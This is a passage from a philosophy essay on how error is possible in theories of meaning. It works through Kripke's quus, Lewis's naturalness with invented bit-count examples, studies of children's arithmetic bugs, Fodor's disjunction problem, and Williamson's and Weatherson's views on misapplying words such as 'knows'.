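The most important objection here is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who reliably answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We would like to say that she means plus and gets these sums wrong. But if her dispositions determine which function she means, then that function gives 10 for 6 and 5, and her answer is correct. An occasional lapse raises the same problem, because a tired pupil who forgets to carry was disposed to forget when tired. The theorist needs to exclude such answers as malfunctions, but she can't do that without first deciding what the person was trying to compute. Theories on which a word means whatever causes people to use it face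 a similar difficulty.

The more general complaint is that a person's dispositions determine what he will answer, while what he means by "+" is supposed to determine what he ought to answer. Some philosophers still defend dispositional accounts against Kripke. One obvious repair is to say that a person means the function that best matches his dispositions, even if a few don't match. But "best" then needs explaining, since a function defined to fit his dispositions, errors included, will always have fewer mismatches than addition.

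In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis argued that quaddition is less natural than addition, and to that extent less eligible to be what "+" means. Someone who adds goes on doing the same thing when the numbers get large, whereas someone who quadds does one thing with small numbers and something else with large ones. Lewis said that a person could take up quadding to tease philosophers, but would have to go out of his way to do it.

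### The cost of an exception

We can use invented numbers to see how this could make the pupil wrong. Suppose the numbers to be added run from 0 to 99, so answers run from 0 to 198. The pupil slips on 5% of sums, and when he slips, every wrong answer is equally likely. He has a long record of correct answers and then writes 5 for 68 + 57. He may mean plus and have slipped, or he may be following a bent rule, "add, except that 68 + 57 is 5".

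We can treat a rule as less natural the longer its description is, which puts longer rules at a disadvantage from the start. Length and improbability can both be measured in bits. An event with a chance of 1 in 2ⁿ has an improbability of n bits, and specifying one item from a list of 2ⁿ takes a description n bits long.

There are 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so naming the exceptional pair takes log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. Naming its value takes log₂ 199, or 7.6 bits. The bent rule is therefore about 21 bits longer than addition. The chance that someone who means plus slips and writes exactly 5 is 0.05 ÷ 198, or 1 in 3,960, which takes 12 bits to encode. The pupil's correct answers add the same number of bits on both readings, so we can leave them out.

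| Cost in bits | Plus, with a slip | Bent rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra length of the rule | 0 | 20.9 |
| One answer of 5 | 12.0 | 0.1 |
| Total after one such answer | 12.0 | 21.0 |
| Total if he gives the same answer again | 23.9 | 21.1 |

(The bent rule pays 0.1 bits for each answer because someone who follows it might also have slipped.)

After one deviant answer, an error is more probable than a bent rule by about 9 bits, or roughly 500 to 1. If the teacher sets the same sum a week later and the pupil writes 5 again, the bent rule is more probable by about 3 bits, or 7 to 1. Without the penalty for length, all rules start out equally probable, and the bent rule is more probable after a single answer, by nearly 3,800 to 1. The same reasoning would favor a bent rule whatever wrong number the pupil wrote, because every number is correct under some bent rule, so the pupil would never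 be judged wrong.

A finding of error depends on how often the pupil slips as well as on the penalty. If the pupil slips on only one sum in 10,000, a slip that produces exactly 5 adds 20.9 bits to the mistaken-addition reading, and the two readings have equal totals. The slip rate takes account of explicable error, as Davidson advises.

Quus also takes fewer bits to specify than a single listed exception. It needs a boundary between 0 and 99 (6.6 bits) and a value beyond it (7.6 bits), which makes 14.3 bits if we ignore those needed to state its general form. If the pupil has never added a number above 56, the odds favour error over quus by only about 5 to 1. I wouldn't rely on so small a lead, especially as eleven similar rules, with boundaries from 58 to 68, fit his answers equally well. The teacher can get stronger evidence by asking for 80 + 70. An answer of 150 would count heavily against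 all twelve rules, and another 5 would count just as heavily against plus.

This calculation has two limits. First, it measures length in a vocabulary that already contains addition. If the vocabulary instead had a single sign for the bent rule, like the invented word for the 200 boats, that rule would be short and addition would take the extra 21 bits. Second, nobody has worked out how long a definition of addition would be on Lewis's own measure.

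The calculation also treats the pupil's meaning as a hidden fact for which his answers are evidence. Kripke's sceptic denies that there is any such fact, and one of the ten proposals he rejects is that plus is the simplest hypothesis. Simplicity can help someone choose between hypotheses only if one of them could be true. Lewis's use of naturalness is meant to escape this objection, because he holds that the naturalness of addition is part of what makes it true that the pupil means addition. The calculation in bits illustrates how such a weighting could work, but it isn't evidence that meaning is weighted this way.

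The calculation treats the second answer of 5 as strong evidence of another rule because it assumes that slips are independent. But a pupil who has memorised "7 × 8 = 54" will give that answer every time, and no teacher would conclude that he means something unusual by "×".

### Pupils who follow the wrong procedure

Psychologists who study arithmetic distinguish slips from systematic errors. In *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, VanLehn (1983) describes slips as unsystematic mistakes, such as 7 − 3 = 5, that experts also make. He traces systematic errors, which come from consistently applying a faulty method, to missing or mistaken knowledge of the skill.

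John Seely Brown and Richard Burton published the best-known study of such methods in 1978. They borrowed the word "bug" from programming, where a program with a small fault may run and give the wrong result only in certain cases. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) defines a bug as a precisely specified, faulty version of a procedure. Anyone who says that a child has a particular bug is predicting which sums he will get wrong and which digits he will write. Some examples from subtraction follow.

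| What the pupil does | Sum | His answer | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the smaller digit in each column from the larger | 143 − 28 | 125 | 115 |
| Borrows ten without reducing the next column | 143 − 28 | 125 | 115 |
| Copies the bottom digit wherever the top digit is 0 | 140 − 21 | 121 | 119 |
| Takes every borrow from the leftmost digit | 662 − 357 | 215 | 305 |

The two faults at the top of the table give the same answer to 143 − 28, because 8 − 3 and 13 − 8 are both 5. They give different answers to 143 − 27, 124 and 126. A tester therefore has to choose sums for which the procedures she has in mind give different answers.

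Brown and Burton broke subtraction down into small operations, such as comparing two digits and deciding whether to borrow. They worked out what answers a pupil would give if one of these operations were faulty, then compared the predictions with the answers of 1,325 pupils to a test of 15 sums. Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, reports that more than 20% of the answer sheets matched one of the predicted faults on every sum, and that another 20% came close. In 107 cases the pupil borrowed from zero incorrectly and missed all six sums that required it, which ordinary marking would show only as a score of 60%.

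An earlier report by Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, shows how hard it can be to spot a bug. For much of a school year, a teacher believed that one boy's arithmetic was random. When a column came to more than 9, the boy wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the units digit. In one word problem, he correctly worked out that he needed to add 2975 and 1828, but he answered 3191. His teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

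Later researchers analysed the work of thousands of pupils with a program called Debuggy and found 76 subtraction bugs. The program predicts that a pupil who skips over zeros when borrowing will answer 98 to 305 − 117, where the correct answer is 188, but will get 315 − 117 right. According to Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (this is John Burton, not Brown's co-author), programs of this kind fail to diagnose about half of the children they analyse. Somebody must also list the faulty procedures beforehand. The system in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students’ Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (Feldman, Cho and colleagues, 2018) instead infers from pupils' answers how they have wrongly combined basic skills.

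Some of these pupils are in much the same position as Kripke's imaginary adder. VanLehn notes that every curriculum he knows introduces borrowing with two-column sums such as 65 − 19. The tens column is the leftmost column in these sums, so they fit both the correct rule, "borrow from the next column to the left", and the rule "always borrow from the leftmost column". A pupil who learns the wrong rule will answer 365 − 109 with 166 instead of 256. In a sample of 375 pupils with bugs, six borrowed this way.

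The lessons also fit a third rule, "always borrow from the tens column", yet to VanLehn's knowledge no pupil has followed it in problems that require borrowing from another column. So pupils who learn from the same finite examples strongly prefer some ways of continuing them to others. VanLehn explains that they must have some preferences because, if a rule may contain any number of "or" clauses, a learner who relies on examples can identify it only after seeing every possible case.

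Length of definition doesn't explain this pattern very well, since "tens column" is no longer than "leftmost column", so the pattern supports Lewis less than it seems to. VanLehn also considers the idea that learners choose the rule with the fewest "or" clauses, but he prefers the hypothesis that they expect at most one new clause per lesson, partly because it explains why lessons divide where they do. His hypothesis predicts that pupils taught the same examples in scrambled lessons would acquire different bugs. He is sure that they would, but says the prediction still needs checking.

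### What the pupil means by "minus"

The earlier calculation also applies to a pupil who misses all six sums that involve borrowing from zero. Treating his answers as slips takes 12 bits each, or 72 in total, while picking one bug from a list of 76 takes about 6. Specifying a bug would have seemed to take more bits before anyone studied them, but a missing step is a short change to a procedure on any sensible count. The pupil is clearly following a different procedure. If that procedure also determines what he means by "minus", he has made no mistakes at all, and the calculation that identified an error in 68 + 57 = 5 identifies none in his six answers.

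One possible answer to the sceptic, which Sider lists, is that a person means addition because he has always used a certain method, such as working in columns and carrying. But method alone can't show that a pupil with a bug in his subtraction means subtraction, because every faulty method computes some function correctly. We need another reason to hold him to subtraction when neither his answers nor his method conforms to it.

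The reason is that he uses the word as part of a language he shares with other people. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain the idea with an example of Hilary Putnam's. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", we take her to have said something false. Her word still stands for beeches, partly because her community has long used it for them and partly because she defers to experts about which trees it applies to. Mandelkern and Linzen also describe a student, Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, although the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is true only of Gödel.

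The pupil has the same relation to his class. He learned "minus" from his teacher, asks her for help when he gets stuck, and hands in his answers for her to mark. When she tells him that 305 − 117 is 188, he doesn't reply that she has misunderstood his sign. He means subtraction by "minus", as the class does, so his answer of 98 is wrong even if he followed his procedure exactly. Brown and VanLehn describe bugs as reflecting "mistaken beliefs about the skill", which makes sense only if the pupil's beliefs are about the skill the class is learning.

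If a man calls 200 ketches "yawls", his record alone suggests that he uses the word in his own way. But if he would stop calling them that when shown a nautical dictionary, it is more plausible that he means yawl by the word and has been wrong 200 times.

Deference also accounts for two facts about children better than a theory based on procedures does. First, bugs are unstable: VanLehn reports that they appear and vanish over short periods, and that one sometimes replaces another in the middle of a test. If the procedure fixed the meaning, "minus" would change its meaning between one sum and the next, whereas on the deference view only the child's mistake changes. Second, many children make errors that no program can diagnose, and their teacher can mark their answers wrong without finding a rule behind them.

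Deference can matter even when the rival reading is not gerrymandered. Schoenfeld describes how John Clement, Jack Lochhead and Elliot Soloway asked college students to write an equation for "There are six times as many students as professors at this University", using S for the number of students and P for the number of professors. The correct equation is S = 6P, and 63% of them got it right. On this and three similar problems, more than four-fifths of the wrong answers had the numbers the wrong way round, as in 6S = P.

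We can easily find an interpretation on which 6S = P is true. We write "3 ft = 1 yd" to mean that three feet go with one yard, and the students who wrote the equation might have meant that six students go with one professor. Some of them drew a professor on one side of a desk and six students on the other. This reading is familiar and simple, so naturalness gives us little reason to reject it. The equation is wrong because, in the question the students were answering, S stood for the number of students.

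Naturalness alone, without deference, might explain why the pupil's answers count as errors in subtraction. Subtraction has a short definition, because 143 − 28 is just the number that gives 143 when added to 28. The function computed by taking smaller digits from larger ones has a clumsier definition, since it depends on how we write numbers in base ten. A believer in reference magnetism could therefore say that the pupil means subtraction because it is the most natural function that roughly fits his answers. This may work for a pupil who misses a few sums. It is much less convincing for one who gets every sum with borrowing wrong, because the poor fit might outweigh the advantage in naturalness. If deference settles what they mean, both pupils mean subtraction, so long as they are trying to do what the class does.

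Even if the pupil means what his class means, an interpreter still has to say what the class means. Its members, and everyone they learned from, have added only finitely many pairs of numbers. A version of quus with a high enough boundary fits everything they have ever written, and the sceptic can ask why their "+" doesn't stand for that. Deferring to experts won't help, since they have never done sums beyond that boundary either. Lewis can answer that addition is the more natural of the two functions, so his account adds something that deference can't.

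Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, gives up looking for a fact that fixes the meaning. He says instead that we may describe a speaker as meaning plus if her answers agree with ours in enough cases. That would let us describe most of the children in Brown and Burton's study as meaning plus, although it is vague how much agreement is enough. Because this test compares each speaker with the rest of the community, it also offers no obvious way to say that a whole community has been getting a sum wrong.

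## A cow called a horse at night: rival explanations of error

Causal theories of meaning, like dispositional ones, have trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose a farmer says "horse" when he sees a horse, and sometimes when he sees a cow on a dark night. We would naturally say that he means horse and has mistaken the cow for one. But on the simplest causal theory, a word stands for whatever reliably causes people to use it, and both horses and cows on dark nights reliably cause the farmer to say "horse". The theory therefore implies that his word means "horse or cow on a dark night" and that he was right about the cow.

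Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the unwanted meaning joins two conditions with "or". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the best-known version comes from a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor, who hoped to explain in causal terms how thoughts come to be about things. In the Encyclopedia's example, both dogs and blows to the head cause a certain mental symbol, and a causal theorist needs a reason to deny that the symbol means dog-or-blow-to-the-head. Fodor wrote about mental symbols, but the same question arises for spoken words.

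On a causal theorist's interpretation, the farmer makes no error, for the same reason as in the boat example. The interpreter there took "yawl" to mean everything the companion had called a yawl. The causal theorist takes "horse" to mean everything that would prompt the farmer to say "horse", so nothing that prompts the word can fall outside its meaning. Her interpretation is harder to dismiss than the list of 200 boats because it covers cows the farmer has never seen, and so predicts what he will say on the next dark night, and because it takes only seven words to state.

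### Lewis's answer and some harder competitors

Lewis can answer that "horse" means horse because horses form a more natural class than horses together with cows on dark nights. A cow joins the larger class at nightfall and leaves it at sunrise, although nothing about the cow has changed.

We can use invented numbers to test how much this answer explains. In daylight, the farmer has said "horse" of 100 horses and "not a horse" of 100 cows. On dark nights, he has said "horse" of five cows. Two of those times, he then walked over with a lantern and said "No, it's not a horse". We can assume that cows look like horses from a distance only on dark nights, and that one man's lantern doesn't change this.

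| What "horse" might mean | True remarks (of 207) | Was he wrong about the five cows at night? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horse | 202 | Yes |
| Undetached horse part | 202 | Yes |
| Mammal | 105 | No |
| Horse or cow on a dark night | 205 | No |
| Animal that looks like a horse from a distance | 205 | No |
| Horse, or cow on a dark night with no lantern beside it | 207 | No |

The simple disjunction fits only three more of the farmer's remarks than "horse" does, so naturalness has little to outweigh. If he had checked all five cows, the two readings would have tied. The reading with the lantern would still have been ahead, but it is even less natural because it needs a further condition to accommodate his corrections.

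Naturalness gives us no reason to reject the hypothesis that the farmer means mammal by "horse", because mammals form a natural class. But his usage rules it out, since he regularly denies that cows are horses. A child who had applied "horse" only to horses and to cows in the dark, and had never denied that anything was a horse, might well mean mammal.

The look-alike reading is the counterpart of Schwarz's "animal that looks like a tiger from a distance". If we define the look-alikes in the same way, the definition contains the whole definition of a horse and adds an observer and a distance, so horses are more natural. But we could instead describe the outline directly, as large and four-legged with a long neck and a hanging tail. Outlines are fairly easy to define geometrically, whereas a definition of a species has to cover anatomy or ancestry, so the look-alikes might turn out more natural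 than horses on Lewis's measure. Nobody has worked out either definition, so it is too early to say that naturalness excludes this reading.

Schwarz has another way to exclude the cow from what "horse" applies to. According to a familiar story, people called whales fish until scientists discovered that this was wrong, because "fish" had always stood for a natural kind that doesn't include whales. Schwarz doubts the story, but he thinks that even if it were true, we could explain it without magnetism. Competent speakers would know that a fish must resemble other fish in biological constitution and evolutionary history, as well as in looks. If the farmer's community uses "horse" in this way, a cow that looks like a horse isn't one by the speakers' own standards. Other words, such as "bachelor", have no such standard, so nobody will discover that a man isn't a bachelor because he lacks some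 hidden feature that typical bachelors share.

Schwarz also objects that magnetism would let words have meanings that none of their users know. He imagines introducing the word "poiu" for anything that is the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. If the more natural class attracted the word strongly enough, "poiu" would mean only members of the administration without anyone knowing it.

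Chalmers makes a similar case with the word "gold" in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*. "Gold" refers to the element, not to a class that also includes fool's gold, and the element is more natural. But speakers who learn the facts about fool's gold judge for themselves that it isn't gold. If naturalness could override such informed judgments, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about Europe's borders. Chalmers concludes that naturalness mostly affects reference through what speakers would say once informed. We know what the farmer would say, because he took back his remark when he could see the animal.

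Chalmers accepts that speakers' own theories can't fix the reference of every word, for the reason Newman gave Russell. He notes that naturalness might have to fix the reference of only one word, "natural", and speakers' theories could then fix the reference of the others. He finds this idea pleasing but odd, and suggests looking for other outside constraints, such as the role a word plays in people's reasoning.

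"Undetached horse part" is adapted from an example by the philosopher W. V. Quine. If people say an unfamiliar word whenever a rabbit runs past, the word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since the two always appear together. Lewis can rank horses a little above their parts in naturalness, because the definition of the parts is a phrase longer and a hoof doesn't much resemble an ear. But according to Schwarz, Lewis didn't worry about which thing a single word stands for if several assignments give whole sentences the same truth conditions. Horses and horse parts could be such a case, with suitable adjustments to words like "one" and "same". The choice doesn't affect whether the farmer was mistaken, because a cow has no horse parts either.

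### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, first published in 1987, is that cows on dark nights make the farmer say "horse" only because horses do. If he had learned to call horses "nags", cows in the dark would have made him say "nag" instead. But the connection with horses doesn't depend on the connection with cows. If he had better eyesight, cows would stop prompting the word, but horses still would. Fodor calls this pattern asymmetric dependence, and on his theory a word means the cause on which its other causes depend. Lancaster University's *Fodor*, a set of course notes, presents the theory as his explanation of robustness, his term for the fact that a symbol can mean cow even though other things sometimes cause it.

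Critics have accused Fodor of begging the question. It is natural to explain the dependence by saying that the farmer means horse by "horse", and applies the word to a cow only when he takes the cow for a horse. Then the meaning explains the dependence, not the other way round. A defender can reply that Fodor offers only a sufficient condition. If the pattern exists, the word has that meaning, and we can describe the pattern without mentioning meaning, whatever explains it. Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, argue that Fodor's conditions are not both sufficient and naturalistic. *Naturalizing Semantics* contains a related objection. Fodor says that in some errors a person who is labelling things misapplies a mental symbol, but his notion of applying a symbol depends on the concepts it is supposed to explain.

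Look-alikes are a problem for Fodor's test too. The farmer says "horse" when he sees horses because of how they look. If horses came to look like giraffes, he would stop calling them horses, but he would still say "horse" when he saw anything with the old look. The word's connection with horses therefore depends on its connection with the look, so Fodor's test seems to select "thing that looks like a horse" as its meaning. A defender can reply that the farmer also recognises horses by their whinny, smell and hoofprints, so no single appearance is essential. Only an open-ended list of appearances would cover all the cases.

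This reply works only if the items on the list don't add up to a single property that could appear in a causal law. Fodor's defender must also deny that "horse or cow on a dark night" picks out such a property. If one law connected that combined property with the word, there would be only one connection, not two with one depending on the other. Excluding miscellaneous properties from laws comes close to Lewis's view that some properties are more natural than others. The defender can say that every science distinguishes laws from accidental patterns, and that biologists study horses without defining them in terms of quarks. On this view, differences between properties affect meaning only through causal laws, so there is no need for a separate rule that words favour natural classes. That is a reasonable defence, but it concedes that a causal account can count the farmer as mistaken only if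 it also distinguishes between kinds of property.

### Biological function

Fred Dretske, another philosopher who explained meaning in causal terms, first used learning to explain error. During lessons, a teacher makes sure that the child says "horse" only when there is a horse, and this fixes the word's meaning. The child can make mistakes once the lessons end. But if a cow on a dark night would have prompted the word during the lessons too, the lessons also fit the meaning "horse or cow on a dark night". *Naturalizing Semantics* concludes that this appeal to learning doesn't establish that misrepresentation is possible.

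Dretske also used function to separate the causes that determine what a state is about from those that don't. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. If the function of a mental state is to indicate horses, the state has malfunctioned when a cow causes it. Ruth Millikan's account of function relies on history. Roughly, a thing's function is what its predecessors did that explains why more things of its kind exist. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, though most never do, so something can fail to perform its function nearly every time. Her account therefore allows for systematic error, which a theory based on frequency can't easily do. Millikan also applies the idea to words, which speakers keep copying because past uses helped people communicate.

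A state's history often fits more than one function. A frog snaps at flies and at any other small dark thing that moves past. Its ancestors survived because the things they snapped at were mostly flies. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake if the function of its visual state is to indicate flies, but not if the function is to indicate small dark moving things. Naturalness doesn't obviously help, because "small dark moving thing" may well have a shorter definition than "fly". In the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a philosopher of mind adds that functional and informational theories don't distinguish cows from undetached cow parts, since whatever indicates one also indicates the other.

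An explanation based on the word's history handles the farmer's disjunction better. People kept the word "horse" because it helped them deal with horses, and calling cows "horses" in the dark helped nobody. This rules out the disjunction without ranking classes by naturalness. But everything useful that people have done with the word so far also fits the meaning "horse until 2050, and cow afterwards". A defender of the historical explanation would say that the date played no part in making the word useful, and that biologists omit conditions that make no difference from all their explanations, not just those about meaning. Lewis could agree, and add that we can't say which conditions make no difference unless some properties are more natural than others.

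### Mistakes we would make ourselves

Richard Grandy's principle of humanity (1973) rests on the view that we translate people's words mainly to predict what they will do, as Siantonas (2023) explains in *Knowledge and Content*. We can't observe their beliefs and desires directly, but we know how our own fit together, so we ask what we would think and say in their position. If we would have formed a false belief there, we should attribute that belief to them.

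In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini, and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher". That man isn't a philosopher, but a philosopher is drinking one out of sight in the garden. An interpreter who wanted only to make Paul's remark true would take him to be talking about the man in the garden. Grandy thinks that is plainly wrong, because in Paul's place we would have no beliefs about someone we hadn't seen but might easily misjudge a man in front of us. Similarly, we know how a cow looks to us on a dark night, so we expect the farmer in the field to think it is a horse. We can use the principle to work out what he believes but not whether he is right, which depends on the animal. An interpreter who would have made the same mistake can therefore describe his belief correctly without noticing that it is false.

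Schwarz objects that a theory meant to explain what it is to have thoughts about anything shouldn't mention the contents of our own thoughts. The principle of humanity explains what the farmer means by comparing it with what we mean, and leaves what we mean unexplained. Schwarz would replace it with particular assumptions about people. For the farmer, the relevant assumption would be that people easily confuse large animals in bad light.

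An interpreter who imagines herself in the farmer's position also has to decide which features of it matter. She includes the darkness and ignores the day of the week. A believer in naturalness will say that she is relying on real similarities between his situation and hers. Grandy's defender can reply that she is relying on her own habits of comparison, which help her predict other people because they mostly share them, whether or not the habits follow anything in nature. This reply is convincing for neighbours but less so for a speaker who groups things very differently from the interpreter, because she would then predict him badly and might also misidentify his mistakes.

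### Knowledge instead of truth

Timothy Williamson accepts that an interpreter should be charitable, but he thinks Davidson chose the wrong thing to maximise. In *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement*, he argues that reference by its nature maximises knowledge, not truth. *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization* (McGlynn 2012) discusses an example that Williamson later used to support this. In the example, Emanuel wrongly believes he can read people's life stories from their faces. He looks at a stranger, Celia, and makes a long series of judgments about her, each beginning "She is". Almost all are false of Celia, but by chance they are all true of Elsie, whom he has never seen or heard of.

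If the best interpretation were the one that made most of Emanuel's beliefs true, he would be thinking about Elsie. But if "she" refers to Elsie, his judgments are lucky guesses and none of them is knowledge. If it refers to Celia, he at least knows that she is standing in front of him. Maximising knowledge therefore gives the intuitive result that he is thinking about Celia and is nearly always wrong about her. Siantonas applies the same reasoning to the shape of the earth. Davidson once suggested that nobody had ever really believed that the earth is flat, because people so badly wrong might not have been thinking about the earth. On Williamson's principle, people who lacked the observations needed to know that the earth is round could have been thinking about it and been wrong.

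A principle that maximises knowledge can still leave people with false beliefs, Siantonas explains, because an interpreter has to give each word or concept the same content wherever it occurs. Suppose Tom says "All bloofs are verns", "All verns are miggles" and "Some bloofs are not miggles". At least one of the three is false whatever his words mean, so even the most generous interpreter must find him wrong about something.

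The farmer is a harder case for Williamson than Emanuel is. If horses and cows are the only large animals in the area, the farmer says "horse" at night only when there is a horse or a cow. On the disjunctive reading, his remarks about the five cows are then true, and not by luck, so they plausibly count as knowledge. In that case, 205 of his remarks express knowledge, compared with 202 on the ordinary reading. Maximising knowledge over these remarks therefore removes his error, just as maximising truth does.

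Siantonas describes Beatrice, who believes "All swans are white" but readily gives this up when Europeans reach Australia and report black swans. If we interpreted her word "swan" as applying only to the white kind, her earlier belief could count as knowledge, which would make her more knowledgeable. But her readiness to change her mind suggests that she was wrong before the news arrived. Siantonas therefore proposes choosing the interpretation on which a person is best disposed to acquire knowledge, instead of counting what the person happens to know.

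Williamson can reply that his principle applies to a person's whole system of thoughts. The farmer also believes that a horse at midnight is still a horse at noon, and that a healthy horse can learn to carry a rider. On the disjunctive reading, the first belief is false and the second at least doubtful, and the farmer has many similar beliefs. This probably favours the ordinary reading if words like "still" and "rider" keep their usual meanings. An interpreter who may also reinterpret those words can avoid attributing these errors to the farmer, and Williamson would then need a reason to prefer the ordinary meanings of all the words together.

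McGlynn thinks that even in Emanuel's case, knowledge doesn't explain whom he is thinking of. Suppose Emanuel sees Celia in a mirror, so that his judgment "She is standing in front of me" is false as well. He now knows none of the things he says, whichever woman he is thinking of, but he is still thinking of Celia. In another example, Jane has taken a hallucinogenic drug and seems to see several people in her cubicle, of whom only Helen is real. Jane happens to attend to Helen, and correctly judges that she has freckles and green eyes. Jane doesn't know these things, since she knows that she is hallucinating and could easily have attended to one of the imaginary figures. Yet her thoughts are about Helen, apparently because Helen is causing them.

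Williamson appeals to naturalness explicitly in his answer to M. G. F. Martin, who imagined a person looking at two identical pink sweets and thinking "That's pink" of the one on the left. She would know this of either sweet, so counting knowledge doesn't settle which one she means. Williamson replies that her thought has a causal connection to the left sweet through which she could learn more about it. In similar cases where she does learn more, "that" refers to the left sweet. He says that reference is a natural relation and so doesn't switch to the other sweet merely because she learned nothing further in this case. Williamson here relies on the naturalness of reference itself, whereas Lewis relies on the naturalness of the things referred to.

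The same reply could cover Jane, since the beliefs she forms about Helen after the drug wears off will be knowledge. McGlynn admits that he has no counterexample to this weaker principle, but doubts that it shows a close connection between reference and knowledge. Williamson wanted the original principle mainly because it implied that most of our beliefs are true, and the weaker one doesn't imply this. Siantonas asks why a sober Jane counts as close enough to the actual one, when a brain in a vat that imagines a tall woman doesn't refer to a tall woman beside the vat, whom it could have known about if it had had eyes.

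McGlynn considers another version, on which a type of causal connection allows us to refer to things if it gives us knowledge of them in normal cases. He thinks the proposal is empty if the normal cases are just those in which people acquire knowledge. Williamson's defenders need another way to explain why Jane's situation is abnormal when she is drugged, or the farmer's when it is dark.

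## Gettier cases: whether a whole community can misapply "knowledge"

The pupil's teacher can correct his subtraction, and the farmer can correct himself by fetching a lantern. It is harder to see how everyone who speaks a language could misapply one of its words while knowing all the relevant facts. Neither deference nor bad light can explain such an error, because a whole community has nobody to defer to and its members already know the facts. If they can still be wrong, something other than their own informed judgments must settle what the word applies to, and naturalness is an obvious candidate. Brian Weatherson used "knows" to argue that a whole community could make this kind of error.

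### Boris and the cardboard cow

On a traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief, meaning a true belief that the person has good reason to hold. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to this analysis, and philosophers now call similar examples Gettier cases. WritePhilosophy's student guide *Counterexamples* has a simple one. Boris looks into a field, sees what looks like a cow, and says "There's a cow in that field". He is looking at a realistic cardboard cutout, but a real cow happens to be standing behind it. His belief is true, and he has the same sort of reason for it that people usually have when they see a cow. Yet almost all philosophers judge that he doesn't know there is a cow in the field.

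According to Weinberg, in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, the need to accommodate these counterexamples is nearly universal in the theory of knowledge. He notes that Gettier's was one of only two possible cases of a conclusive refutation in philosophy that David Lewis listed. A well-known variant is less clear. Henry looks at a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes, and *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* reports that people's intuitions divide over whether he knows that it is a barn.

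The argument against the traditional analysis is that it implies Boris knows there is a cow, when he doesn't. Weatherson agrees that Boris seems not to know, but questions whether that is true. A claim can still seem true after we have learned that it is false. Weatherson's example is an axiom about classes proposed by the logician Gottlob Frege, which still looks obvious to people who know that it leads to a contradiction.

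### How the verdict could be false

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, begins with reference magnetism, a view he then attributed to Lewis and has since rejected. On that view, a word's meaning balances fit against naturalness. For a theory of knowledge, fit means having few counterexamples and few unacceptable consequences, while naturalness means being simple and explaining knowledge in theoretically important terms. A theory that does badly on counterexamples may therefore still be the best overall.

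He then argues that people have misapplied words in this way before. They used to call whales fish and deny that the sun was a star, and he thinks these claims were false. They later learned more about whales, but he thinks they could have corrected themselves just by studying the other animals they called fish and finding that living in water wasn't the most important thing those animals had in common.

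Another of his examples concerns Gilbert Ryle, who held that an innocent act such as scratching one's head is neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice's work on conversation suggests instead that it is odd to call an act voluntary unless there is something suspicious about it, but that an odd remark can be true. This lets "voluntary" stand for a more natural property and also explains Ryle's mistake.

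Weatherson next compares justified true belief, whose three conditions are all simple and important, with its rivals. Philosophers who deny that Boris knows have proposed more complicated analyses, and others have kept finding counterexamples to those. Weatherson infers that no reasonably natural property closely matches the way people use "knows". Justified true belief may then be the natural property that best fits this usage, even though the fit is not close. If it is, "knows" means "has a justified true belief", Boris knows that there is a cow, and almost everyone who has considered such cases has been wrong. Weatherson calls it "possible (although perhaps not likely)" that the analysis is plausible enough to keep. His main aim is to stop philosophers from treating one counterexample as decisive.

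Weatherson explains shared error without relying on experts or a public standard. He supposes that each person has her own language, which depends on how she is disposed to use words, and that a shared language is a collection of these overlapping personal ones. We suspect a child's politics if he says "It isn't fair for girls to get as much as boys", but if he says "It is fair that dreams are purple", we suspect that he means something else by "fair". Weatherson thinks natural properties are so scarce that people with somewhat different habits of use will usually mean the same one. A whole community can then be wrong together, because each member means a property that doesn't quite match how he or she uses the word.

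We can use invented numbers to see what the argument requires. Suppose a community has given 1,000 verdicts about who knows what. We score each candidate meaning of "knowledge" by the number of verdicts it makes true, minus a penalty for each clause in its definition.

| Candidate meaning of "knows" | Verdicts made true | Clauses | Score at 0.1 per clause | Score at 1 per clause | Score at 10 per clause | Score at 200 per clause |
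| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True belief | 850 | 2 | 849.8 | 848 | 830 | 450 |
| Justified true belief | 950 | 3 | 949.7 | 947 | 920 | 350 |
| Justified true belief, plus seven clauses to exclude cases like Boris's | 985 | 10 | 984 | 975 | 885 | −1,015 |
| Whatever matches every verdict | 1,000 | 60 | 994 | 940 | 400 | −11,000 |

With a penalty of 0.1, the community is right in every case. With a penalty of 1, it is wrong about 15 odd cases but right about Boris. A penalty of 10 gives Weatherson's result. With a penalty of 200, "knows" means true belief, so if a gambler was sure on a hunch that a coin would land heads, and it did, he knew it would. Weatherson needs a penalty between 5 and 100, and nobody knows how to measure the penalty.

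The result also depends on which verdicts we count. Suppose we ask the community about 500 more people in Boris's position and it says that none of them knows. These verdicts are all true on the ten-clause analysis and all false on justified true belief, so the penalty must now be above 76 for justified true belief to win. Counting only everyday remarks would avoid this, since people seldom meet anyone like Boris, but Weatherson says that meaning depends on people's dispositions, and they are disposed to say that Boris doesn't know.

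### Is justified true belief natural?

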